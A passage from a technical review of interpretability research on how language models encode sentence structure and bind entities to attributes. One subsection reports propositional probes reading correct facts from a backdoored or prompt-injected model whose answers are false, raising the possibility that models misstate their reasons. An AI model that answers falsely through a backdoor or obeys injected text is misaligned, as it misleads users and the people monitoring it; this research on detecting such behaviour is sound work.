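| present tense | move a prepositional phrase | 0.892 |
| present tense | move a relative clause | 0.958 |

The ten figures in the table average 0.96. If each counts as one type, the other 21 must average about 0.87, so these examples are better than typical. Some of the shortfall may be due to the tasks themselves, since GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right without any edit.

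The relative-clause result is a counterpart to AlterRep in a model with about 20 billion parameters. Suppose the edit moves "who praised the chef" from "the tourist" to "the economists". In the present tense, the verb must then change from "praises" to "praise", and an answer counted as correct only if the model made that change as well. The edits in GPT-OSS were much more extensive than the single flipped vector in BERT, so their higher success rate doesn't show that GPT-OSS relies more on grammar than BERT does.

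When the edit replaced a word, changing only the vectors at that word's position worked almost as well as changing them all, but the same restriction substantially lowered accuracy when the edit moved a word to a new role. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a word's identity is stored fairly locally, while information about structure is spread across tokens. In the "polite" example, after a local edit, the vectors at "tourists" and the full stop would still represent the adjective as attached to the object, so the model would have conflicting evidence.

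That finding is relevant to anyone who explains a model's answer by pointing to one word. The word's own vector may show which adjective the model read without showing which noun that adjective described.

### Sentence structure or word order?

Moving an adjective changes its grammatical role, but it also changes its place in the line of words. An edit might therefore succeed by telling the model that "polite" is now the second word. McCoy and colleagues separated the two explanations with pairs of edits like these:

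| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian. | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian. |
| The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian. | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian. |

In both rows, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth. In the first row, it moves from a phrase that modifies the subject into the object. In the second, it moves from the object into a phrase that modifies the object. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence should work equally well on the other.

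They tried both edits on both sentences, and did the same with relative clauses and with moves in the opposite direction. The table gives the range of accuracies:

| Modifier in the sentence | Task | Matching edit | Edit from the other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| prepositional phrase | passive | 0.94–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 |
| prepositional phrase | present tense | 1.00 | 0.00–0.07 |
| relative clause | passive | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.53 |
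| relative clause | present tense | 0.98–1.00 | 0.04–0.61 |

The result for prepositional phrases is about as clear as such a test can be. For relative clauses, the wrong edit sometimes worked more than half the time, though never as often as the right one, so word order, or something correlated with it, may explain part of the model's behaviour there. The edits are still the study's best evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammatical structure. The quality of the fit is weaker evidence, because in the grammar tasks roles based on syntax fitted the vectors only slightly better than roles based on position.

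### Pairs that the formula had never seen

Even when an edit succeeds, the model might instead be using unrelated codes for "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object", as in the scheme with a separate code for every pairing. DISCOVER could reproduce that scheme, because the scheme is a special case of the tensor product in which W could assign any vector to each pairing.

McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted the formula without some of the pairings the model had seen. If "doctor" as subject was withheld, the formula can predict the right vector only by combining what it learned about "doctor" elsewhere with what it learned about other subjects. This works only if the model builds its codes from reusable parts.

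The comparison needs a baseline, because a solver can fill some gaps by elimination. Take the list A M C D Q W, and suppose the positions of A, C and D are new pairings. A solver that knows the other three can write _ M _ _ Q W. Three letters remain for three places, which allows 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements, and only one is correct. The best possible accuracy without reusable parts is then 1/6, or 1/n! for n new pairings:

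| New pairings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.008 |

One new pairing is uninformative, because a solver can always work it out by elimination. The baseline is also generous, since it assumes the solver knows exactly which letters are left over.

With larger numbers of new pairings, the formula performed well above the baseline for almost all the small letter networks. It also did so for the vectors at full stops in seven language models, except in some first layers, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. As a check, the researchers built a network that used an unrelated random code for each pairing. DISCOVER fitted that network well on familiar pairings but failed completely on new ones, so the test can distinguish the two schemes.

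The success depended on an extra penalty that encouraged the formula to use fewer dimensions. With five new pairings, accuracy for three of the language models was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The penalty can't create regularities that the model's vectors lack, so the result still holds. But a failed test, such as the one on arithmetic, could be due to a poor fit or to a lack of structure.

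The test concerns how a model encodes combinations it already handles, not whether it can handle new ones. Earlier studies found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when the word appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic codes only for the combinations in its training data.

### What the researchers had to supply

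DISCOVER requires roles to be specified in advance. For each task, McCoy and colleagues wrote a procedure that assigned every token a role, using what they knew about arithmetic, Python or English. A good fit shows that these roles contain at least the information in the model's vectors, but they may also include distinctions that the vectors don't encode. For example, roles based on positions from both ends could perfectly fit a network that encodes only positions from the left. The 2020 work included a version that learned its own roles, but on much smaller networks.

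The sentences were also simple. They came from small hand-written grammars, and every word was a single token. The three grammar tasks never repeated a noun, verb or adjective within a sentence, so they excluded the case Jackendoff highlighted, "the small cat chased the big cat". Even on these sentences, analyzing GPT-OSS took more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on ordinary prose, where a researcher often can't list the relevant roles in advance.

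The clearest evidence against a purely grammatical account comes from the vector at the full stop, which McCoy and colleagues examined in seven language models, including GPT-OSS. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, then replaced the vector with the formula's version. For sentences with varied structure, roles based on each word's position counted from both ends of the sentence worked consistently and substantially better than roles based on a dependency parse.

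The researchers suspected that the reconstruction task favoured word order, so they trained new networks to produce a parse from the same vector, but word position still mattered more than grammatical structure. The full stop's vector seems to encode the sentence mainly as a sequence, from which another network can work out the grammar. Studying only that vector would therefore give a misleading picture of GPT-OSS, whose vectors across the whole input respond to structural edits.

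In the full-stop experiment, the separate network reconstructed 71% of the varied sentences exactly from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS. It reconstructed 96% from the formula's approximations of the same vectors, although it had not been trained on such approximations. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors follow the role-and-filler pattern imperfectly, and that the approximations follow it more closely.

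They use this to take a middle position in the debate that Fodor and Pylyshyn began. They argue that neural networks approximate a symbolic program, rather than simply running one or making symbols unnecessary, and that the departures from it may be useful for the less rule-bound parts of language. The jump from 71% to 96% fits this view, but it also comes partly from the formula receiving the full list of words and roles, which lets it restore details that had faded from the model's own vector. The result does show that the reconstruction network had come to rely on a pattern the formula reproduces.

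### One formula for several methods

If language models do encode sentences in this way, the formula should explain why other methods for studying these models work. Zhang and McCoy derived four such methods from the formula and compared each derived version with the ordinary one, using digit sequences and sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef".

To derive a linear probe for the subject, one reverses W as far as possible to recover the grid, unbinds the subject role to get a filler vector, and compares that vector with each noun's. Because every step is linear, the steps combine into a single table of probe weights. The derived probes were about as accurate as trained ones, and they also did poorly on the digit positions where trained probes did. One fitted formula gives the probes for subject, verb and object, whereas ordinary probes must each be trained separately.

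Activation patching follows from a subtraction. In the experiment with "actor" and "linguist", the two prompts differ only in the filler of the subject role, so at any given layer and token their vectors should differ by

W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject).

Zhang and McCoy added this difference to the vector from the "actor" prompt instead of running the model on the "linguist" prompt and copying a vector. They did this at every layer and token in three models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The effects on the models' answers correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher, and on the researchers' score the two differed by less than 0.0014 on average. Adding the difference also reproduced how the information moves along the sentence from layer to layer.

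The same subtraction explains why analogies work with vectors. The code for 2 1 7, minus the code for 3 1 0, plus the code for 3 5 0, should equal the code for 2 5 7, because 3 1 0 and 3 5 0 differ only in second place, where 1 becomes 5. In the small networks, the vector nearest the result was the right one 99.2% of the time. Zhang and McCoy also built sparse autoencoders from the formula, with one feature for each pairing of word and role. Their autoencoders reconstructed the models' vectors slightly less well than trained ones, which can give a feature any strength instead of only marking it present or absent.

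Most of this agreement, though impressive, doesn't depend on binding. With a fixed template, a model that stored an unrelated vector for each pairing of word and role would produce the same results. Subtracting one vector and adding another would still replace "actor as subject" with "linguist as subject", a linear probe could still find the subject, and the analogies would still cancel. The formula also fit language models less closely than one would expect from the patching scores. It accounted for more than 60% of the variation in their vectors at the full stop, compared with over 90% in models designed to produce sentence vectors.

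Testing the formula on pairings that were withheld when it was fitted can distinguish reusable parts from unrelated codes, as a similar test did for McCoy and colleagues. Zhang and McCoy ran an exploratory test of this kind and found that the formula also fit the new pairings. This result supports binding more directly than the near-perfect match with activation patching does.

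## How language models link entities to attributes, and reading those links

In the GPT-OSS experiments, each sentence described one event, and grammar determined which noun an adjective belonged to. Longer texts spread facts about several people over several sentences, so a model has to track which facts belong to whom. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short passages in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in (Bangkok).

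They found that models attach a shared tag to each pair. The vectors at "Alice" and "France" both contain one tag, and the vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand" both contain another. When the question names Bob, the model selects the country whose tag matches Bob's. A researcher who can find the tags can change the links the model uses and read them without asking the model anything.

### Exchanging the tags

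Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model simply adds the tag to its code for the word:

vector at the k-th entity = code for the entity + b_E(k)

vector at the k-th attribute = code for the attribute + b_A(k)

They call b_E(k) and b_A(k) *binding vectors*. What Alice and France share is the number k, since names and countries have different binding vectors.

Addition works here because the model keeps a separate vector for each token. The vector at "France" needs to hold only one country and one tag, so it is clear which tag goes with France. Adding everything in the passage into a single vector would lose these links.

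Take some invented vectors with three entries. The first entry stands for France, the second for Thailand, and the third for the tag, which is 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. To exchange the countries' tags, we add the difference between the two tags to one vector and subtract it from the other:

| Word | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (2, 0, 1) | add (0, 0, −2) | (2, 0, −1) |
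| Thailand | (0, 2, −1) | subtract (0, 0, −2) | (0, 2, 1) |

"France" now has the tag that matches Bob's, so the model should answer that Bob lives in Paris and Alice lives in Bangkok, although the passage still says the opposite.

In a real model, the tag doesn't have an entry to itself. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by subtracting the vector at the first country from the vector at the second and averaging over 500 samples. The countries varied, so their codes cancelled out. The researchers then made the exchange in LLaMA 30B and held the passage's other vectors fixed. The table gives the percentage of answers that still matched the original passage:

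| Edit | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99 | 100 |
| exchange the countries' tags | 0 | 3 |
| exchange the names' tags | 0 | 1 |
| exchange both | 97 | 99 |
| change the countries' vectors in a random direction | 98 | 100 |

The fourth row is the best evidence for shared tags. The second exchange restored the original answers, because Alice and France had matching tags again. If the edits worked by damaging the vectors, two edits should have done more damage than one.

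The tags are not specific to passages about capitals. In passages with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the tags with differences measured in other passages. The model's accuracy was 88% when these came from other passages about capitals, 87% when they came from passages that listed all the names before any of the countries, and 71% when they came from descriptions of coloured shapes. It was only 47% when they came from short biographies, compared with 33% for guessing.

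Blends of two tags also worked if they were far enough from the other person's tag. When they were too close, the model did no better than guessing. The exchanges worked better in larger models of the LLaMA and Pythia families. On one question-answering task, however, the model used a different mechanism that linked the attribute directly to the entity.

### A few directions for the order of mention

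The tag's number, k, is the pair's place in the order of mention, not the word's location in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position codes so that the two names appeared to trade places, the answers hardly changed. The model seems to record whether a pair came first or second and then use that record.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found where attention uses this record. Their prompts placed nine objects in nine lettered boxes, such as the jam in box Z, and asked which box held a particular object. Some attention heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter.

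To isolate the role of order, Lee and colleagues multiplied every entry of the query at the end of the prompt by every entry of the key at a letter, which gives the same kind of grid as a tensor product. They averaged the grids for boxes whose place in the list matched that of the jam, averaged the grids for the other boxes, and subtracted one average from the other to cancel out whatever the two had in common.

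In Llama 3.1 8B, two or three directions were usually enough to describe the difference, so the order of mention occupies a *low-rank subspace*, a small part of the space of possible queries and keys. A similar comparison for the object's identity gave nine or ten directions. The researchers then swapped the correct box's key with another box's key along these directions only. Swapping either the order or the identity directions moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had a negligible effect.

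### Three ways to find the answer

These heads use both the order of mention and the identity of the object. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, worked out how language models combine the two. Earlier studies had mostly used two or three pairs and concluded that models retrieve answers by order. With lists of 20 clauses such as "Tim loves tea", Gur-Arieh and colleagues found three mechanisms:

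- The *positional* mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth clause, say, and takes the answer from the fourth clause.
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the word "Tim" to find the clause that contains Tim.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has already found.

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem with questions like "Who loves tea?" The vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", because "tea" comes later and a token draws only on earlier tokens. The model therefore can't find the answer by searching for a name whose vector contains "tea". An earlier step has to produce a pointer to "Tim", which the model then follows.

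All three mechanisms give the same answer to an ordinary question. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an interchange intervention with two prompts, in which each clause says what one person loves:

| Prompt | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| second | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

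They ran the model on the second prompt and copied its vector at the last token into the run on the original prompt, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what that vector specifies:

| The copied vector specifies | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| the second clause (positional) | jam |
| the clause with Ann (lexical) | ale |
| the word "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
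| nothing the model uses | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the copied vector might already contain the answer instead of a pointer to it. The researchers therefore changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, a word missing from the original prompt. Copying the vector at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. So the vector held a pointer at the earlier layer, and the original prompt contained nothing for it to point to.

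In Gemma 2 2B, position alone decided the answer when the copied vector specified a clause near the start or end of the list. When it specified a clause in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from nearby clauses. For these middle clauses, the model relied more on the lexical mechanism when the question asked for the last item in a clause, and more on the reflexive mechanism when it asked for the first. The researchers found the same pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

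They then wrote a formula that gives each clause i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × (height at i of a bell curve centred on clause P) + w_lex if i = L + w_ref if i = R

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select clauses P, L and R, which are clauses 2, 1 and 3 in the example. The bell curve spreads the positional signal over neighbouring clauses, and its width depends on P. The weights w_lex and w_ref depend on L and R. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

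With 20 clauses, there are 8,000 combinations of P, L and R. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over 150 interventions for each combination, fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations, and set aside half of the rest for testing. The similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, depended on which of a clause's three items the question asked for:

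| Formula | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| clause P only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| the same probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The older account, in which the model always answers from clause P, did worse on average than treating all clauses as equally likely. The abstract reports "95% agreement" for the full formula. This score compares averaged probabilities, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicted 95% of the model's answers.

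The mixture also changed with the length of the text. When the researchers added about 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except in the first clause. They suggest this could explain why language models often overlook facts in the middle of long documents.

### When the text changes the links

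Facts can also change partway through a text. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used prompts in which Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then contains an instruction to swap the contents of boxes R and S, followed by a question about what Box R contains. A model could rewrite both box-object pairs as soon as it reads the instruction, or it could leave them unchanged and redirect the lookup from Box R to Box S when it reaches the question.

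The results for Gemma 2 9B support redirection. Oh and Demberg copied vectors between runs on prompts that differed in one box or one object. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the sock's first mention in the prompt. If the model had rewritten the pairs, that information should have passed through an updated vector for Box R. Copying the vector at the end of the swap sentence also had less effect than copying the one at the final colon, where the model produces its answer.

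The researchers traced the redirection to particular attention heads. They took one group of heads' attention weights from a second prompt, whose answer was in the first pair, and copied them into the model's run on the original prompt, where the first pair contains the rabbit. This raised the score for "rabbit" by 6.79. When the second prompt had different objects and its answer was an egg, copying the weights raised the score for "egg" by only 0.26. These heads therefore determine which position the model reads from and don't carry the object itself.

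Changing the tag in those heads' queries redirected their strongest attention to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. Changing the tags in both the queries and the keys redirected it in 12% of cases; the two changes should cancel out. In two Llama models, the tags seemed to be mainly in the keys, so different models may implement the same strategy differently. Most of the tests involved three boxes and a single swap, and every object was a single token.

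### How training shapes the mechanism

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated why models develop tags without being designed to. They trained small networks from scratch on strings like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for which the right answer is "tall". The actual training strings used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so a network couldn't memorise which attribute went with which name. After training, the researchers swapped the tags and counted how often the answer changed to the other attribute.

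It changed in 23% of cases with a vocabulary of five tokens and in nearly all cases with larger vocabularies. The rate also fell to 44% when each token had appeared only as a name or only as an attribute during training. A plain network without attention reached 100% after training on varied data. Li and Webb conclude that the variety of the data matters more than the architecture.

That conclusion may not carry over to full-sized language models. Every string had the same five-part layout, so a network could have used each pair's fixed position as its tag. This would be much harder for a network without attention in ordinary text, where a name and its attribute can appear anywhere.

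Further training can also change a model's existing mechanism. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer Transformer on descriptions such as "red circle and green triangle". Each shape was then assigned an item, and the model had to name the item that went with, for example, the red shape. It was perfect on lists of up to eight shapes, the longest it had seen in training, but scored 37.2% on longer ones.

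Buzeta and colleagues trained the model further, first on pictures of the shapes and then on a mixture of pictures and text, still with no more than eight shapes. Its accuracy on longer texts rose to 69.5%. Using the interchange intervention from *Mixing Mechanisms*, they found that the original model retrieved its answers almost entirely by position. After training on pictures, it mostly used the lexical mechanism, which they call *symbolic* because it also applies to pictures. They suggest that pictures discouraged the model from using position because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture.

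Another possible explanation is that images take up many tokens, so training on them also gave the model experience with longer inputs. To test this, the researchers trained the text-only model with meaningless tokens between the pairs. Its accuracy on longer texts rose to 57.5%, a gain more than half as large as the one from images, but it still retrieved answers mainly by position. Training with both images and meaningless tokens gave 83.6% accuracy. Longer inputs therefore seem to improve accuracy by themselves, while the change in retrieval mechanism depends on images.

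The same change appears in released models, but it is smaller. Buzeta and colleagues measured the ratio of symbolic to positional effects in three generations of Qwen models and found it was higher in the versions that handle images. The ratio was 1.50 with images and 1.38 without in Qwen 2, 1.28 and 1.22 in Qwen 2.5, and 2.46 and 1.82 in Qwen 3. The two versions of a released model may differ in more than their training on images, so the small Transformer is better evidence about the cause. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its links may need to check the method again after further training.

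### Reading statements from activations

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used the tags to read whole statements from a model's vectors. From the passage "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the method should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). An ordinary probe can detect that "Greg" and "nurse" are both present, but a *propositional probe* must also detect that they belong together. The researchers hoped such probes could reveal when a model's answers depart from the text it was given.

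The model was Tulu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. The method first applies four linear probes to the vector at every token, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe outputs either a value from its list, such as "nurse", or no value. The method then assigns each country, occupation and food to the name with the best-matching tag.

To find where the model stores the tags, Feng and colleagues moved the tags of two people to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess which attribute belonged to whom. They then looked for pairs of small changes, x to a name's vector and y to an attribute's vector, that together restored the link. If F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answer, the table of second derivatives

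H = ∇x ∇y F(x, y)

shows which directions for x and y work together. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, form the *binding subspace*. Exchanging two people's vectors within this subspace made the model exchange its answers about them.

The method compares two tokens by projecting their vectors onto the binding subspace and taking a dot product that gives more weight to the stronger directions. Suppose the subspace has two directions and, after weighting, Greg is (1, 0), Laura is (0, 1) and "nurse" is (0.9, 0.2). "Nurse" then scores 0.9 with Greg and 0.2 with Laura, so the method outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

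Feng and colleagues trained the probes on passages from simple English templates. Each passage gave the country, occupation and favourite food of each of two people. GPT-3.5 rewrote other template passages as short stories and then translated the stories into Spanish. The researchers compared the probes' outputs with the probed model's answers to questions about the same facts.

The table below uses two measures. One is the share of passages with all six statements correct. The other, *overlap*, is the number of statements that appear in both the output and the correct set, divided by the number that appear in either. If one of six attributes is wrong, five statements appear in both sets and seven in either, so the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

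| Passages | Probes, all right | Answers, all right | Probes, overlap | Answers, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| templates, prompt injection | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| stories, prompt injection | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, prompt injection | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
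| Spanish, backdoor | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

When nothing interfered with the model's answers, asking it worked at least as well as probing it. Some of the probes' errors were in recognising words rather than linking them. In Spanish, for example, the food probe found the right set of foods in only 58% of passages.

### True links and false answers

The lower rows of the table cover two ways of making a model answer falsely. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants an instruction in the text the model reads. The injection cut the overlap for the model's answers to about half but barely affected the probes. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour, added in training, that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The backdoored model gave no correct answers about the Spanish passages, while the probes' overlap was 0.68.

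With the backdoor, the probes still recovered most of the facts, even though the model's answers were all false. But they got all six statements right for only 9% of passages, compared with 26% before the backdoor, so the result is overstated when it is described, as it often is, as the internal statements staying correct.

The third setting was gender bias. The passages specified the gender and occupation of two people, and sometimes the pairing went against a stereotype. In those cases, both the model's answers and the links in its vectors were less accurate, but the drop was significantly smaller for the links. Reading the links therefore reduces the bias that affects only the model's answers, but not the bias in how it links the words.

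The probes may have succeeded with the backdoor partly because they read vectors that the model computes at the passage's words, before it reaches the question. If the backdoor mainly changes how the model answers questions, it would leave most of those vectors intact. The injected instruction is a harder test because it came before the passage and could have altered every vector that followed.

These results are a reason to be cautious about using a model's own words to explain its decisions. Someone who read only the backdoored model's answers might conclude that it had misunderstood the passage, even though its vectors contained most of the right links. If a model can misstate simple facts that it has represented correctly, it could also misstate its reasons. Feng and colleagues didn't test that directly, because they asked the model only about facts. The probes can show that an answer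 contradicts the passage, but not why the model gave it.

The comparison between probes and false answers used only one model, which was built on Llama 2, released in 2023. Later studies have found related binding mechanisms in newer Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The studies by Gur-Arieh, Lee, Oh, Buzeta and their co-authors tested how such models retrieve facts, but not whether the links remain accurate when the answers are false.

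The probes also can't report a name or an occupation that isn't on their lists, which had between 14 and 60 values each. The tools in the next section avoid this limit by describing activations in ordinary sentences. The probes also infer the relation from the type of attribute, so they report any country linked to Greg as the country where he lives, even if the passage says that he has just left it.

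The word probes and the tags both assume that the model stores information linearly, as directions that researchers can add and subtract. The method could miss links that a model stores in another form, such as the direct links that Feng and Steinhardt found on one task. The matching was also less reliable in passages with three people, where it did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

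Texts in which the facts change would cause a further problem. In Oh and Demberg's example, the model correctly answers that Box R holds the sock, but it seems to do so by redirecting the lookup and leaving the original pairs in place. A probe that matched tags at the first mention of each box would probably still wrongly pair Box R with the rabbit.

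## Built-in structure compared with explanations made after training

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B's concepts into the model, whereas propositional probes read an already trained model. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a method as built-in if its interpretable parts lie on the model's path from input to output, so that modifying them directly alters the output.

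Strubell and colleagues' replaceable parse meets this standard, because a better parse gave better answers. Some other methods that look built-in have not been shown to meet it. For example, Nandi and colleagues never changed a tree inside a trained TreeReg model to see whether its predictions would change.

### The case for each side

Post-hoc methods work on any model whose activations a researcher can read, and some need only the model's outputs. They don't change the model, so its performance stays the same. Researchers can also use them to study questions that nobody thought of before training.

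An explanation made after training comes from a second tool, which can misdescribe the model. As Gao and colleagues point out, many attribution methods fit a simple stand-in to the model's behaviour around one input, and sparse autoencoders reproduce the model's vectors only approximately. A probe may find information that the model never uses.

Built-in structure avoids this gap wherever it applies, because the explanation is part of the computation. But the explanation may be incomplete, as in Steerling-8B, where the named concepts cover only the last step and other information can bypass them. Built-in structure can also make training much more resource-intensive, as Mack and colleagues' bottleneck layers did. Sometimes the structure does not reflect the language, as in the Tree Transformer, whose trees mostly failed to match English phrases.

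Interventions can test both explanations based on built-in structure and explanations made after training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A post-hoc tool suggested that the model first represented Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, but the researchers measured the effect in the model itself. The model would probably not have given the predicted answer if the explanation had been wrong.

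### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

To check an explanation in this way, a researcher has to know what the model would have done if one thing had been different. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected texts that make this comparison possible. They asked people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable, changing only the food, service, ambiance or noise each time. This gave 15,089 texts in all.

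In one simplified example, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has four stars. Edited to make the food bad, it becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter" and has two stars. Five people checked each text's aspects, such as food, and five rated the text. For 99% of the edits, most of the checkers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. The edits are still only approximate, because nobody can observe what the same diner would have written if the lobster had been worse.

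The researchers trained BERT to predict the star rating and measured how much its prediction rose when an aspect went from negative to positive. They compared this with the change in the human ratings:

| Aspect | Change in human ratings | Change in BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

A faithful explanation of BERT has to match the last column. An explainer that correctly reported how much service matters to diners would understate how much it affects BERT's output.

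The main measure works on single reviews. If N(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible ratings of review x, the true effect of an edit is

effect = N(edited review) − N(original review).

The explainer predicts this effect without seeing the edited review. Its error is the distance between the predicted and actual effects, averaged over many pairs. Suppose there are only three ratings and an edit changes their probabilities from (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The effect is (0.6, 0, −0.6). An explainer that predicts (0.3, 0, −0.3) has the right direction but half the size. Its straight-line error is 0.42, but its cosine error is 0 because cosine error ignores size.

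Most of the post-hoc methods did worse than a simple baseline. To predict the effect of bad food, the baseline found another review with bad food and the same labels for the other aspects, then took the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. Only two methods tied with it on any measure. One was INLP, which erases a concept by repeatedly removing the directions in the model's representations that reveal it.

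The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline used the new label and a classifier's estimate of the other three aspects, while several of the competing methods had neither. Still, a researcher who relied on those methods would have predicted BERT's behavior poorly.

### A proxy that learns the effects

Several of the same researchers then trained a second network to predict the effects. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with a copy of the original model. They trained it to match the original's output on an ordinary review, and to predict the original's output on an edited review without being given the edited text.

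The version closest to earlier sections uses interchange intervention training. For example, the researchers run the copy on the lobster review and on a different review that complains about cold soup. They then replace the block of numbers reserved for food in the lobster run with the same block from the soup run. The copy is trained to give the output that the original model gives for "Terrible lobster". Only that block indicates that the food is now bad, so training pushes the copy to store its information about food there. For BERT, each of the four aspects has a block of 192 numbers in one vector at the tenth layer.

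After training, the proxy needs no edited reviews. To explain a new prediction, one copies in the food block from any training review with the desired label. These are the straight-line errors on two of the four models tested, after training on human-written edits:

| Explainer | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| best earlier method | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3 rewrites the review | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| proxy with reserved blocks | 0.41 | 0.54 |
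| the same proxy, explaining itself | 0.36 | 0.42 |

For BERT, the proxy lowered the error from 0.74 to 0.45. Part of its advantage came from the edited reviews, which the earlier methods had not used. But when one of the better earlier methods also used them, its error on BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73, so training directly on the effects seems to have mattered more than the extra text.

The method in the GPT-3 row is a strong alternative. GPT-3 writes the edited review, and the original model rates it. This beat the proxy on the LSTM, and current language models would probably write better edits than GPT-3 did. But the method predicts only the change in output and doesn't explain what inside the model produced it.

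Such an account holds for the proxy, but not necessarily for the original. Two networks can give the same answer on every test review but compute it differently, so a food block in the proxy is no evidence that the original has one. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the original with the proxy, which would turn a post-hoc explanation into built-in structure. This would lose little accuracy, since the proxy's F1 score was 0.69 for BERT and 0.68 for GPT-2, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for the originals.

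One example shows why the swaps were necessary. A review complains of loud music and tasteless decorations but praises friendly waiters and delicious pasta. The researchers estimated how much each aspect's block contributed to a positive rating:

| Aspect | Original model | Copy trained with a probe only | Copy trained with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ambiance | +0.03 | +0.25 | −0.24 |
| food | +0.11 | +0.23 | +1.11 |
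| noise | +0.04 | +0.31 | −0.98 |
| service | +0.26 | +0.16 | +1.16 |

All three networks rated the review as neutral, but only the copy trained with swaps had contributions with the right signs. The second copy was trained with a probe so that its blocks would reveal each aspect's label, yet its noise block still appeared to contribute to a good rating. Even the swap-trained copy wrongly gave "delicious" some of the credit for service. These results also come from a single review that the researchers chose.

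### Correcting missed medical hazards

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models instead of explanations made after training. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on one such decision, medical triage. They gave two language models 400 cases, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard that needed action. They then tried to correct each model's missed hazards by editing its internal state.

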